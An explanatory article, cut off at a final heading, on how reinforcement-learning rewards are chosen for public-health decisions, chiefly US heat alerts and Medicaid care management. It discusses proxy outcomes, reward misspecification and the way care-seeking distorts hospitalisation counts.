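# Choosing the reward for sequential decisions in public health: hospitalisations, proxy outcomes and mis-specified objectives

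## How a public-health decision becomes a reward to maximise

Public-health agencies make many decisions repeatedly. A weather office decides each summer morning whether to issue a heat alert, a government reviews its epidemic restrictions every few weeks, and a health charity with few callers chooses whom to telephone next. Money, staff and public patience are limited, and what an agency does today changes what it can usefully do later. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with such sequences of decisions. After each decision the algorithm receives a number, called the reward, and it uses a simulator or past records to search for the way of deciding that gives the largest total reward. Someone has to choose what the reward measures, and the algorithm has no other information about what the agency is trying to achieve.

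Weltz, Volfovsky and Laber (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Methods in Public Health*, argued that reinforcement learning could have a "transformative impact" on problems such as allocating resources in a pandemic, planning tests and sampling hard-to-find populations. An algorithm that weighs the short-term and long-term consequences of each action can send resources only when and where they do most good, so health should improve while spending falls. The same review noted that public health had not widely adopted the method. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, still found a substantial gap between research and deployment in many practical settings. *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a study of resource allocation in Thailand, describes the work outside hospitals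 as smaller than the clinical work, though growing.

Weltz and colleagues measure consequences as "utility to stakeholders". Maximising the reward leads to better health for less money only if the reward reflects how the stakeholders value health and money.

### One county, one summer

Heat alerts are a convenient running example because the decision is small enough to write out in full. In the United States, the National Weather Service issues them to encourage people to drink more and avoid exertion outdoors, and to encourage cities to open cooling centres. Considine, Nethery and colleagues (2023) described the decision in terms of reinforcement learning in *Optimizing Heat Alert Issuance for Public Health in the United States*, and a revised version appeared at an AI conference as *Optimizing Heat Alert Issuance with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The same terms apply to almost any repeated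 public-health decision.

| Term | Meaning | In the heat-alert example |
|---|---|---|
| Episode | One complete run of decisions | One county's warm season, 152 days |
| State, s | What the decision-maker knows that bears on the choice | Heat index (temperature and humidity combined), day of the summer, weekend or not, alerts already issued, alerts left |
| Action, a | The choice at each step | 1 = issue an alert, 0 = do not |
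| Policy, π | A rule that says which action to take in each situation | "Alert whenever the heat index reaches 100°F" |
| Reward, r | The number the algorithm receives after each decision | The day's rate of hospital admissions with the sign reversed, so that fewer admissions mean a larger reward |
| Return | The sum of rewards over a whole episode | The same quantity added up over the summer |
| Alert budget, b | The maximum number of alerts in a season | Eight alerts, say |

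The policy in the table uses the Weather Service's general guideline of 100°F for northern states that lack local criteria (105°F for southern states). A policy can also give probabilities, such as a 30% chance of an alert on a certain kind of day.

The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which the literature writes as J(π):

J(π) = E [ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ], summed over days t = 0, 1, …, H − 1, subject to Σ aₜ ≤ b

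R(sₜ, aₜ) is the expected reward on day t, given that day's state and action. The sum adds the rewards over all H days of the summer, and E averages over the summers, mild or hot, that the county might get while it follows the policy π. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ at 0.99, preventing an admission on the last day of the summer would count for about a fifth as much as preventing one on the first day. Considine and colleagues set γ to 1, because a health agency has no reason to care less about admissions in September than in May.

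The condition at the end of the formula is the budget, b. The algorithm chooses when to issue alerts but not how many. Considine and colleagues set b to the number of alerts the Weather Service had issued in that county and summer, which averaged just under five across the counties they had data for. Someone therefore has to decide separately how many alerts a summer are worth issuing, because the reward doesn't cover that question.

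### Why a sequence is more than a string of predictions

Suppose, with invented figures, that a county has two alerts left and expects hot days on Monday, Tuesday and Friday. A fresh alert would prevent 6 hospital admissions on Monday, 8 on Tuesday or 7 on Friday, but an alert issued the day after another prevents only half as many. A forecaster who considers each day separately issues an alert on Monday because it would prevent admissions, then another on Tuesday because it would still prevent 4. That leaves no alert for Friday, and the two alerts prevent 10 admissions in total. A planner who waited and issued alerts on Tuesday and Friday would have prevented 15.

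The forecaster's predictions were all correct, but they were not enough to decide whether to issue Monday's alert, because the value of that alert depends on what the county could have done with it later. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) argue more generally in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that a model that predicts outcomes can inform the next step but does not directly find the best sequence of actions, because the effect of each action depends on those that follow.

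Reinforcement learning handles this by giving each action a value that includes its later effects. The action value is the expected return from taking an action now and following the policy afterwards. For the best policy, it satisfies a recursion called the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action today equals today's reward plus the discounted value of the best action tomorrow, in whatever state today's action leads to. On the Monday above (with γ at 1), an alert is worth 6 now plus 7 from the best use of the one remaining alert, on Friday, for a total of 13. Waiting is worth 0 now plus 15 later. Scarcity and fatigue don't have to be written into the reward because they enter through the state. An alert on Monday leaves the county with a smaller budget and a wearier public on Tuesday.

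The state therefore has to include the relevant history. The standard theory assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action (the Markov property). Riachi and colleagues explain that this assumption is less restrictive than it looks, since a designer can put a summary of the past into the present state. Because the public remembers last week's alerts, the state should include the number of recent alerts as well as the temperature. *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on allocating scarce resources with language-model agents, uses the same example and separates the weather, which the agency cannot affect, from the alert history and remaining budget, which change with its actions. Public responsiveness may change with them.

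### The true objective and its proxies

The true objective is what the public-health body wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. For heat alerts, it is presumably to minimise illness and death from heat. No agency has a daily count of these. Agencies have hospital claims, death certificates and perhaps ambulance calls, each of which is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the true objective. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, observe that designers use proxies because they are easier to measure or optimise.

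A very incomplete proxy can still lead to the best policy. Hospital admissions might miss half of all heat illness, but if they missed half under every policy, the policy with the fewest admissions would also have the least illness. The reward is mis-specified when the best policy for the proxy differs from the best policy for the true objective. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises the proxy reward while the true objective gets worse. In a clinical example from Riachi and colleagues, an algorithm that chooses a patient's tests as well as the treatment may avoid regular blood tests because they can reveal a worsening infection, which lowers the reward, even though avoiding the tests does not improve the patient's health.

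Pan and colleagues group the ways a proxy can differ from the true reward into three kinds, each with an obvious counterpart in public health.

- Wrong weights ("misweighting"): the proxy contains the right ingredients in the wrong proportions. An epidemic reward that counts both infections and the cost of restrictions, but counts infections too lightly, will produce a policy that reopens too early.
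- Wrong concept ("ontological" mis-specification): the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea. If hospital visits stand for heat illness, an alert that persuades someone with heat exhaustion to seek care will lower the reward.
- Wrong scope: the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area, period or group. A reward that rests on older people's hospital records cannot register the 40-year-old roofer who collapses at work.

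These categories overlap a little. Pan and colleagues classify a COVID reward that leaves out political cost as a wrong concept, but it could also be described as giving political cost a weight of zero. The classification is useful mostly because the faults need different repairs. An agency can correct a wrong weight by arguing about values, whereas a wrong concept usually requires a different kind of data, and a wrong scope usually requires more of the same kind. Not every fault matters in practice. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, only five of nine deliberately faulty proxies led to policies that did worse on the true reward.

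### Why the choice is hard in public health

Considine and colleagues used a group of hospital admissions instead of deaths in their work on US heat alerts because the mortality signal was too weak to optimise a policy against. A single county has few deaths from any cause on a given day. The weather, the alerts and the other available features together explained less than 3% of the daily variation in county death rates, against about 10% for the hospital admissions. A public-health official might well have preferred to use deaths, which most people would name first as the outcome that matters.

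Even for admissions, the effect of an alert is small, and other influences easily mask it. Alerts go out on the hottest days, so a naive comparison tends to show more people in hospital on days with an alert than on days without one.

Then there is delay. Researchers who train algorithms on the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have sometimes used a reward of +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies, with nothing in between. The algorithm must then work out which of many earlier choices deserves the credit or the blame, and it needs far more examples to do so. Designers often respond by adding intermediate rewards, for instance for a falling risk of death. Riachi and colleagues set out when this is safe. An intermediate reward of the form

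F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

leaves the best policy unchanged, where Φ is any score of the state, s is the present state and s′ the next one. With γ at 1 it is easy to see why. Each day's addition cancels part of the day before's, and over the whole episode only the difference between the final score and the first one survives. If every episode ends on the same score, no policy can gain from the additions. Some of the sepsis studies that Riachi and colleagues review used intermediate rewards of another form, and so lost the guarantee. The same worry hangs over any early signal that a health agency might reward because the real outcome takes too long to arrive.

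The records also leave people out. The heat-alert data cover only fee-for-service patients in Medicare, the US federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. The reward therefore excludes everyone under 65, and a policy could do very well on it while missing the days that are worst for building workers or schoolchildren. Leaving out the rest of Medicare is probably less of a problem, since a 2021 report that Considine and colleagues cite found no significant difference between those patients and the fee-for-service ones.

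Finally, a decision often benefits some people and burdens others. The health department counts fewer admissions as a success, but the city pays to keep cooling centres open and a labourer may lose a day's wages. When an outreach team rings one person, another waits. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a review of the evidence a learned policy needs before anyone acts on it, Zhao (2026) notes that healthcare rewards rarely come as "a single, timely, uncontested signal". Even plausible measures can have harmful effects. For example, a reward for short hospital stays can encourage premature discharge. Adding several measures together makes optimisation possible, but choosing the weights requires judgements about severity, timing and whose interests give way. Zhao asks researchers to record who chose the objective and whose outcomes count.

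Zhao also warns against writing an absolute prohibition into the reward as a very large penalty, because an optimiser can still choose the prohibited action if gains elsewhere outweigh the penalty. The alert budget avoids this problem by limiting what the county may do. With a limit of eight, the county cannot issue a ninth alert, however many admissions it would prevent.

Researchers have addressed these difficulties in several ways. The most direct is to count hospitalisations and accept the gaps, as the heat-alert study did. Others use signals that arrive sooner, such as school absences or data on people's movements. Telephone programmes often reward participation itself, for example whether a pregnant woman keeps listening to health messages. Researchers in epidemic control commonly weigh health against the burden of restrictions, either in one combined reward or by setting out the trade-offs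 for someone else to settle. Some researchers assume the reward will be wrong somewhere and constrain the optimiser to stay close to a policy that people already trust.

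## The case for counting hospitalisations: the heat-alert study

A hospital admission is a harm in its own right. An 80-year-old who spends a week in hospital with a blood infection has suffered something that a health agency exists to prevent. The agency therefore needs only a short argument to connect a reward that counts admissions to health, whereas if it counted the people who had heard a warning, it would still have to show that hearing warnings keeps people well.

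Admissions are also easy to count. Hospitals bill Medicare for each stay, so researchers can use existing claims to build daily counts by county and diagnosis, going back years.

Hospitalisations also respond more visibly to heat than deaths do, which is why Considine and colleagues chose them even though environmental health policy often focuses on mortality. An algorithm can improve a policy only if good decisions earn noticeably more reward than bad ones, and a reward based on deaths would have been nearly all noise. The variables in the model could explain 10% of the variation in admissions and under 3% of the variation in deaths. Even the 10% overstates how much the alerts explain, because it includes the effects of everything else in the model, such as a marked fall in admissions at weekends.

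### From insurance claims to a daily count

The study covers 761 counties with more than 65,000 residents each. They make up about a quarter of US counties and hold about three-quarters of the population. For every day from May to September between 2006 and 2016, Considine and colleagues matched each county's Medicare admissions with its heat index and any Weather Service alert, giving roughly 1.3 million county-days.

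The Weather Service sets temperature thresholds for heat alerts, but its local offices use a good deal of discretion. According to Considine and colleagues, about one alert in six went out on a day outside the county's hottest tenth, while 74% of the days in the hottest tenth had no alert. A statistician can therefore compare similarly hot days with and without an alert. If forecasters had followed a strict threshold, it would have been very hard to separate the effect of the alert from the effect of the heat.

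In the published version of the heat-alert study, the reward pools admissions for four of the diagnoses that an earlier study of Medicare patients had linked to extreme heat: septicaemia (a severe infection of the blood), urinary tract infections, peripheral vascular disease (narrowed arteries, usually in the legs) and diabetes with complications. Considine and colleagues left out heat stroke and disorders of fluids and salts, such as dehydration, although the earlier study had linked both to heat. Weinberger and colleagues had found in 2021 that admissions for these two causes were higher on alert days, and suggested that alerts make people recognise their symptoms and seek care, which the reward should not penalise.

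The resulting heat reward does not count heat stroke. Anyone reproducing it should also check how it treats kidney failure. The first version of the paper names kidney failure among the heat-linked causes and does not exclude it. The published list omits it, but both versions report identical admission rates.

### The reward for a single day

An algorithm in training will issue alerts on days when the Weather Service did not, and nobody knows how many people would have gone to hospital in that case. Considine and colleagues therefore fitted a reward model to the past data and used its estimates. The model treats a county's admissions on a given day as a draw from a Poisson distribution, the usual description of how a count of separate events varies around its expected value:

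admissions ~ Poisson( N × λ × (1 − aτ) )

- N is the county's average daily number of admissions that summer.
- λ (lambda) is the level expected on this particular day without an alert, as a multiple of that average. A value of 1.2 means 20% more admissions than usual.
- τ (tau) is the fraction of those admissions that an alert would prevent.
- a is 1 if the county issues an alert and 0 if it does not.

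The reward leaves out N, so that it measures each day against the county's own average:

r = 1 − λ(1 − aτ)

On a hot day with invented values of λ = 1.2 and τ = 0.05, the reward is 1 − 1.2 = −0.20 without an alert and 1 − 1.2 × 0.95 = −0.14 with one. The alert raises the reward by λ × τ = 0.06, which represents 6% of an average day's admissions. In the counties where the algorithms were used, the median was 148 such admissions per 10,000 Medicare enrollees per summer, or about one a day. A county with 10,000 enrollees would therefore need about 17 alerts of this kind to prevent one admission.

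Both rewards in the example are negative because a hot day has more admissions than average. The sign does not affect which policy is best, because only the differences between policies matter. The published version adds one constant to the reward and multiplies it by another, and states that their values do not affect which policy is best either.

Since an alert is worth λτ, it does the most good on a day when many people would otherwise fall ill and many of them would respond, which need not be the hottest day. In the fitted model, alerts can be very effective early in the summer at temperatures that would be unremarkable in August, possibly because people have not yet adapted to the heat or are still paying attention. Alerts are less effective if the county issued one the day before or several in the past fortnight, which Considine and colleagues take as evidence of alert fatigue. The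 model includes only the last 14 days of alerts, so it would not detect fatigue that builds up over several summers.

Eleven summers are not much data for estimating a weak effect in one county, so the reward model shares information across counties. Counties with similar incomes, population density, air pollution, internet use and voting patterns start with similar estimates, which the model then adjusts using each county's own records. Voting patterns are included because political outlook affects how people perceive the risk from heat. The fit produces many plausible sets of coefficients, and the simulator draws a new set at the start of each simulated summer.

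Considine and colleagues also tested the fitting procedure on artificial data for which they knew the true values. Intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so 89.7% of the time. This is reassuring about the procedure, but the model itself generated the artificial data, so the test could not show whether real admissions follow the same equations.

### An assumption inside the objective

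In those equations, τ is given by a sigmoid function, so it always lies between 0 and 1. An alert in this model can therefore prevent many admissions or hardly any, but it can never cause one. This restriction has a large effect on what the algorithm learns.

Assuming that alerts cannot increase hospitalisations is sensible because their effect is so faint in the data. An unconstrained model would probably have found harm in some counties and benefit in others largely by chance, and an algorithm would then have based its policy on those chance findings. Advice to drink water and stay in the shade also seems unlikely to cause many admissions for conditions such as urinary infections. Considine and colleagues also required that past alerts not raise the underlying level of admissions, and that hotter weather not make an alert less effective at a given point in the summer.

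The reward model defines what the algorithm optimises, so the assumption that alerts always reduce admissions becomes part of the objective. Suppose that on a mild day, with λ at 0.9, an alert would raise admissions by 1%. The correct reward would be 0.100 without an alert and 0.091 with one, so the county should save the alert for later or not use it at all. No permitted value of τ can represent this, and the nearest, just above zero, gives the alert a tiny gain. Under this model, a county that still has an alert on 30 September will always increase its reward by issuing it, however cool the day.

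Every unused alert therefore carries a penalty that nobody chose for health-policy reasons. In the first version of their paper, Considine and colleagues list as a general limitation that their results depend on how they specified the reward model, and they give this penalty as an example. They considered methods that learn directly from past records, without a simulator, but thought these would struggle too, partly because the Weather Service often issues alerts several days in a row, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one alert.

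The reward assumes that fatigue makes later alerts less useful but never harmful, so on its own it would do little to discourage a county from issuing alerts through most of the summer. The fixed alert budget limits this problem because the algorithm can only choose when to issue a number of alerts that someone else has set. The assumption would do the most damage if an agency used the same reward to set that number.

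### Training on summers that really happened

Alerts do not affect the weather, so the simulator does not have to predict it. It replays the heat of a real summer day by day, and the algorithm decides each morning whether to issue an alert. An algorithm could overfit to the eleven summers available for each county, so Considine and colleagues added summers from other counties in the same climate region during training. The algorithm could issue no more alerts in a replayed summer than the Weather Service had issued in the real one.

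The algorithms were trained separately in each of 30 counties. Each county had received at least 75 alerts over the eleven years, since estimates were unreliable where alerts were rare. Within each climate region, the selection favoured counties where the estimated effectiveness of alerts varied most from day to day. Timing alerts well can help most in these counties, so they are a reasonable choice for a first test but a poor sample of the country.

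The study held three of its eleven summers (2007, 2011 and 2015) out of policy training and used them to compare the finished policies. However, it fitted the reward model to all eleven. The comparison therefore shows how a policy performs in a summer it was not trained on, but scores it with the same reward model used to train it. If that model is wrong about the effect of alerts, the comparison cannot reveal the error.

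The published version uses four standard learning algorithms. Two of them, DQN and QRDQN, estimate the value of each action and choose the better one. The others, TRPO and A2C, directly adjust the probability of issuing an alert. Without added restrictions, all four performed badly because they had difficulty saving alerts for later in the summer. Considine and colleagues then allowed alerts only on days above a heat threshold, which they tuned for each county. The threshold could range from the median to the 90th percentile of the county's summer heat.

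They compared the results with the Weather Service's actual record and with several simple alternatives. The most important is a threshold rule, under which the county issues an alert every day above its tuned threshold until the budget runs out. An official could follow that rule without reinforcement learning.

### Results against the Weather Service's record

The table gives the main results from Considine and colleagues as changes in admissions per year. They scaled the median county's figure up to the 49 million people enrolled in Medicare in 2011. Each entry is a separate median, so subtracting one column from another does not give exact differences.

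| Policy | Compared with the Weather Service's record | Compared with no alerts |
|---|---|---|
| A2C, hot days only | 222 fewer | 9,902 fewer |
| TRPO, hot days only | 185 fewer | 9,897 fewer |
| Threshold rule | 143 fewer | 9,747 fewer |
| Hottest days of the summer, chosen with hindsight | 113 fewer | 9,603 fewer |
| Days chosen at random | 64 more | 9,697 fewer |
| A2C, any day | 301 more | 9,317 fewer |
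| TRPO, any day | 309 more | 9,321 fewer |
| DQN, any day | 502 more | 8,989 fewer |
| Weather Service's general guideline (100°F or 105°F) | 1,388 more | 7,110 fewer |

The first version tested only DQN and TRPO, and its best learned policy prevents 185 admissions. Considine and colleagues added two algorithms in the final version, published in April 2025, and one of them, A2C, raised the best figure to 222. The other figures in the table are the same in both versions.

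The final version also gives an approximate 95% interval for the estimate of 222. It runs from 491 more admissions a year to 1,131 fewer, so the data are compatible with a policy that does some harm. The paper also reports that the learned policy did significantly better than the Weather Service (p = 0.011). The two results differ because Considine and colleagues handled uncertainty about the reward model differently in each. For the significance test, they averaged each county's results over 1,000 draws of the model's coefficients, then tested whether the 30 averages tended to favour the learned policy. The averaging removes most of the uncertainty about the coefficients. For the interval, they found the median county within each draw and measured how much that median varied between draws, which keeps the uncertainty in. An official deciding whether to adopt the policy should give more weight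 to the interval, because the reward model is the least reliable part of the analysis.

A second check supports the same conclusion. A2C was trained on data from 2006 to 2013 and tested on the next three summers, which is closer to how an agency would use it. The median gain fell to about a sixth of its earlier size and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.121). In 2016 the policy did slightly worse than the Weather Service. Considine and colleagues consider the 2016 result too pessimistic, because a working system would be retrained at least once a year. That is fair, but it hasn't yet been shown that retraining would restore the gain.

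Even at face value, the improvement is small, at 0.03% of the admissions in question, and the threshold rule delivers nearly two-thirds of it. When restricted to hot days, DQN behaved almost exactly like the threshold rule, so in that case the learning added nothing. According to the first version, it is unclear whether a method as complex as reinforcement learning is worth the trouble. But rearranging alerts costs very little, so preventing even a few hundred admissions would be worthwhile.

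A2C tended to issue alerts earlier in the summer than the Weather Service and on fewer consecutive days, as expected of a policy that accounts for fatigue. It did best in counties with small alert budgets, long heat waves and large differences in effectiveness between days. Its results varied more between counties than the threshold rule's, and in some counties it did worse than the existing practice. Considine and colleagues estimate that the national figure would rise to 262 if an agency could identify those counties in advance and keep the existing practice there.

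The right-hand column of the table suggests that, in this model, the number of alerts matters far more than their timing. Alerts on randomly chosen days prevent about 9,700 admissions a year, and the best learned policy prevents about 9,900. Considine and colleagues describe the benefit over no alerts, about 1.4% of admissions, as substantial evidence for continuing to issue them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model rules out harm and so would estimate a small benefit even if alerts did nothing.

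A rough calculation also suggests that the estimated benefit of alerts is too high. The 30 counties had about 13 alerts per summer in the three test years, and by the model's estimate those alerts prevented about 2 admissions per 10,000 enrollees, or 0.16 per alert. Considine and colleagues cite an estimate that a heat wave raises the risk of such an admission by about 10%, which is only 0.1 extra admissions per 10,000 enrollees per day. On these figures, an alert prevents more admissions than a day of the heat wave causes. The comparison is crude because it mixes medians with averages and because, in the model, an alert can lower admissions for up to two weeks.

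The results also show the penalty on unspent alerts. A2C and TRPO produce a probability of issuing an alert each day, and the policies in the table issue alerts at random with that probability. An agency might prefer a yes-or-no rule, so Considine and colleagues also tried issuing an alert only when the probability exceeded one half. On most days it did not, and some counties had no alerts all summer. Under this rule, the restricted A2C policy went from 222 fewer admissions than the Weather Service's record to 3,888 more. Unspent alerts probably also explain part of the general guideline's poor performance, since few days reach 100°F in a cool county.

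All of these totals omit some of the benefit of better alerts, because the reward leaves out younger people, the roughly 40% of Medicare patients outside the fee-for-service programme, and the excluded diagnoses. In the first version, Considine and colleagues suggested that later work could combine several kinds of health data, or even proxies such as missed school days and mobility records.

### Later uses of the simulator

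Considine and colleagues released the simulator as an open-source package called weather2alert, which lets other researchers train algorithms on the hospitalisation reward without handling patient records. *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning*, which shares an author with the heat-alert study, used the package to test policies that generate explanations for their decisions. Each day a language model proposed five rules in plain English, such as issuing an alert above 105°F if at least three alerts remain. A reinforcement-learning component picked one rule, and the language model acted on it.

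After 2,000 simulated days, this method earned more reward than PPO, another standard learning algorithm, and more than a version of PPO trained for 100,000 days. But 100,000 days is only about 660 summers, whereas the learners in the first version of the heat-alert study trained for about 100,000 summers. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the rule-based method learns quickly than that it eventually finds a better policy.

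The researchers instructed the language model to minimise the long-term impact on "health and mortality", but the simulator scored it on Medicare admissions for a few diagnoses. Someone who read only the instructions might conclude that the policy had reduced deaths, which the simulator does not measure. The total reward also included a language model's score for how informative each rule was. *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* stresses that the work is purely simulated and that any real use would need regulatory approval and much more testing.

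### Acute care as the target for Medicaid patients

Hospital use is a more promising reward where it is common and where staff can do more than issue a warning. Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations*, used it as the reward for care management, in which teams of community health workers and others help patients with complicated medical and social problems. Their data cover 3,175 people in Virginia and Washington who were in care management in 2023 and 2024 and insured through Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes. Just over half had been to an emergency department in the previous six months, and 23% had stayed in hospital.

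At each decision the algorithm recommends one of nine actions, which include watchful waiting and help with food, housing, transport, mental health, substance use or a chronic illness. The main part of the reward is a penalty for each emergency visit or hospital admission. Basu and colleagues added smaller rewards for lowering a patient's calculated risk score, for avoiding an acute event (with more credit for patients at higher risk) and for choosing an action that matches the patient's main area of need. The algorithm receives this last reward for choosing an action the designers consider suitable, whether or not the patient stays out of hospital.

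The learning method, SARSA, estimates the value of an action from what followed it in the records, including the next action the staff took. To evaluate the policy, the researchers trained a second model to predict how patients would fare under different actions, and applied it to patients held back from training. The estimated share of patients with an acute event was 46% under the learned policy and 58% under existing practice, a difference of 12 percentage points (95% interval 2.2 to 21.8). At that rate, following the algorithm's advice for about eight patients would prevent one event.

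This effect is far larger than any in the heat-alert study, but no patient received care on the algorithm's advice. Basu and colleagues call for a randomised trial and accept that unrecorded differences between patients could have distorted the estimate. They are somewhat reassured by a second statistical method, which gave 11.2 points, but that method adjusts for recorded differences in two ways and cannot correct for unrecorded ones. All six researchers are affiliated with Waymark, a San Francisco care company, and they describe the programme as the work of a single vendor. A care management company has an interest in showing that its methods work, which makes an independent trial more important.

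Support for substance use made up 26% of the algorithm's recommendations but less than 0.1% of what the care teams had done. The records therefore contain very little evidence about what happens to patients who receive that support, and a quarter of the new policy depends on the prediction model's extrapolation. Basu and colleagues had chosen SARSA partly because it should stay close to existing practice, but it did not do so for substance use support.

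Among other kinds of help, mental health support fell from 34% of actions to 4%, housing assistance from 10% to 3% and food assistance from 9% to 1%. From a review of 200 cases, the researchers argue that the algorithm often identified substance use as the source of a patient's anxiety or depression, and that it detected when hunger or poor housing was making an illness worse. The second claim is hard to reconcile with how rarely it recommended food or housing assistance. A family may badly need both without ever visiting an emergency department, so a reward based mainly on acute care gives little credit for providing them.

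## What hospitalisation counts measure besides illness

A hospital admission is recorded only after someone falls ill, that person or a relative decides the illness needs a hospital, they get there, and a doctor decides to keep the patient in. A change at any of these steps changes the count. In the heat-alert data, for example, admissions fall markedly at weekends. People presumably develop as many blood infections on a Saturday as on a Tuesday, so most of that fall must come from how patients and hospitals behave.

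Hospitalisation counts can still work as a reward if the share of ill people who go to hospital stays the same whatever the agency does. Heat alerts can change that share, because they often list the symptoms of heat illness and advise people to get help, and some people follow that advice. The care-seeking effect is this change in the share of ill people who go to hospital, as distinct from any change in how many people are ill.

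### How a protective alert can lower the reward

The figures below are invented. They assume that hospitals admit everyone who comes.

| | No alert | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| People seriously ill | 100 | 97 |
| Share who go to hospital | 50% | 55% |
| Admissions | 50 | about 53 |
| Ill people without hospital care | 50 | about 44 |

The alert prevents three cases of serious illness and brings more of the remaining patients to a doctor, so a health department would want it. But admissions rise by nearly 7% (0.97 × 1.10 = 1.067) and therefore lower a reward that penalises them.

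A small increase in care-seeking is enough to produce this result. With 97 people ill, admissions stay below 50 only if fewer than about 51.5% of them go to hospital. An increase of about 1.5 percentage points cancels the whole benefit in the admissions count, and a larger one makes the alert look harmful.

The reward also favours messages that keep ill people away from hospital. Suppose a different alert prevents no illness but warns of long waits in emergency departments, and the share of ill people who go to hospital drops to 45%. Admissions fall from 50 to 45, so this alert earns the highest reward of the three options while leaving 55 ill people without care. An algorithm that could choose the wording of alerts would learn to use this one, which is reward hacking in the strict sense.

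In the heat-alert study's reward model, an alert cannot increase admissions, so a protective alert that did increase them would look useless rather than harmful. The algorithm would still save its alert budget for other days.

### Hospital admissions on days with alerts

The best evidence that this happens comes from Weinberger, Wu and colleagues (2021), whose *Heat warnings, mortality, and hospital admissions among older adults* covers Medicare patients in 2,817 US counties from 2006 to 2016. They tried to match each alert day with a day without an alert in the same county and month, with a maximum heat index within 2°F. The comparison day also had to be more than three days from any alert. They found matches for 92,029 alert days, just over half of the total. The unmatched alert days were hotter, averaging 106°F against 101°F, so the findings may not hold for the most dangerous days.

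The middle column of the table gives the risk on alert days divided by the risk on similar days without an alert, adjusted for year, day of the week, holidays and the heat of the previous two days. The last column comes from a separate check of how strongly each outcome responds to heat, in which Weinberger and colleagues compared the study days with days that were on average about 12°F cooler.

| Outcome | Alert vs no alert (95% interval) | Hot day vs cooler day |
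|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 1.005 (0.997–1.013) | 1.011 |
| Heat stroke and other external causes | 1.094 (1.038–1.152) | 1.446 |
| Fluid and salt disorders | 1.040 (1.015–1.065) | 1.081 |
| Kidney failure | 1.008 (0.986–1.031) | 1.079 |
| Urinary tract infections | 1.004 (0.984–1.025) | 1.034 |
| Septicaemia | 1.000 (0.984–1.016) | 1.016 |
| Peripheral vascular disease | 1.019 (0.984–1.056) | 0.997 |
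| Diabetes with complications | 1.000 (0.969–1.031) | 1.007 |

Heat alerts were not associated with fewer deaths or fewer admissions of any kind. Admissions for heat stroke were about 9% higher on alert days, and admissions for fluid disorders such as dehydration were about 4% higher. These are the two conditions an ordinary person would connect with hot weather, so Weinberger and colleagues suggest that alerts help older people recognise their symptoms and get treatment. If alerts had mainly kept people out of the heat, both admissions and deaths should have fallen.

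They call this reading speculative and offer another explanation for the unchanged death rate. Alerts may make people more careful about heat in general, including on hot days without an alert. The comparison days would then share the benefit, and the study would not detect it.

### Care-seeking or leftover heat?

Forecasters issue alerts when they expect dangerous heat. If alert days were slightly more dangerous than the days they were matched with, in ways the matching did not capture, admissions would be higher on alert days even if everyone ignored the alerts. The alert days were slightly hotter, averaging 101.2°F against 100.4°F for the matched days.

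The last column of the table allows a rough test of how much this matters. If the risk of heat stroke rises evenly with temperature, a gap of 0.8°F would raise admissions by about 2%, well short of 9%. To explain the full 9%, alert days would have to be as dangerous as days 3°F hotter than their partners. For fluid disorders, the figure is about 6°F. Kidney failure responds to heat about as strongly as fluid disorders do, so the same 6°F difference should have raised kidney admissions by about 4%, above the top of the interval in the table. People are much less likely to link kidney failure to the weather than thirst and dizziness, so the contrast favours care-seeking as the explanation.

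This doesn't settle the matter. A hidden difference of 3°F would be consistent with every interval in the table, and a smaller one would be enough if the risk of heat stroke climbs steeply on the hottest days, which it may well do. The heat-stroke estimate is also sensitive to adjustment. The raw count was 19% higher on alert days (2,052 admissions against 1,728), and the adjustments removed about half of that difference. However, adding the same day's heat index and air pollution to the model barely changed the results. When Weinberger and colleagues looked only at alert days of 100°F or more, kidney failure also rose, by 3.1%, which makes the contrast that favoured care-seeking less clear.

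Deaths are a useful check on studies of this kind, since alerts are unlikely to increase deaths by prompting people to see a doctor. In *The Use of a Quasi-Experimental Study on the Mortality Effect*, Heo, Nori-Sarma and colleagues (2019) used forecasting errors in seven Korean cities to separate the effect of alerts from the effect of heat. They compared heat waves that forecasters had predicted with heat waves they had missed, then subtracted the difference between false alarms and ordinary days. They found 1.7 more deaths per million people per day with alerts (95% interval 1.1 to 2.3). Heo and colleagues explain that a positive figure may reflect the heat itself, so it need not mean that alerts cause deaths. If heat can distort a comparison designed to remove its effect, it could also account for some of the extra admissions in the American data.

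Emergency visits in San Diego present the same problem. In *Heat alerts and emergency department utilization*, Luque-García, Enaworu and colleagues (2026) analysed 443,106 adult visits to one health system during the warm seasons of 2012 to 2023. After adjustment for temperature, visits for heat illness were 21.8% higher under a heat advisory (95% interval 1.6 to 46.1) and 35.8% higher under the more serious heat warning (3.5 to 78.3). Among people aged 65 and over, visits for all causes were 12.7% higher under a warning. The Medicare study also found an increase, but Luque-García and colleagues give more weight to the explanation that illness persists despite the alert. They also acknowledge that alerts reflect forecast information that the day's maximum temperature does not capture, and that their design cannot separate this from the effect of the alert.

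The study also compared hot days that had an alert with equally hot days that forecasters had missed, which should come closer to isolating the alert's effect. The number of visits was about the same. However, this comparison used only the total number of visits for all causes, and heat illness accounts for 0.66% of those. A 30% rise in heat-illness visits would add about 0.2% to the total, far too little for the study to detect.

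Care-seeking therefore seems likely for dehydration and heat stroke, but nobody has measured the size of the effect. The two explanations require different changes to the reward. An agency could remove the distortion from heat by issuing some borderline alerts at random and comparing the outcomes. Even a perfect experiment would not remove the care-seeking effect, because if alerts prompt people to seek care, they really do raise admissions. The agency would have to measure a different outcome, or measure how ill people are when they arrive.

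### New York's lower threshold

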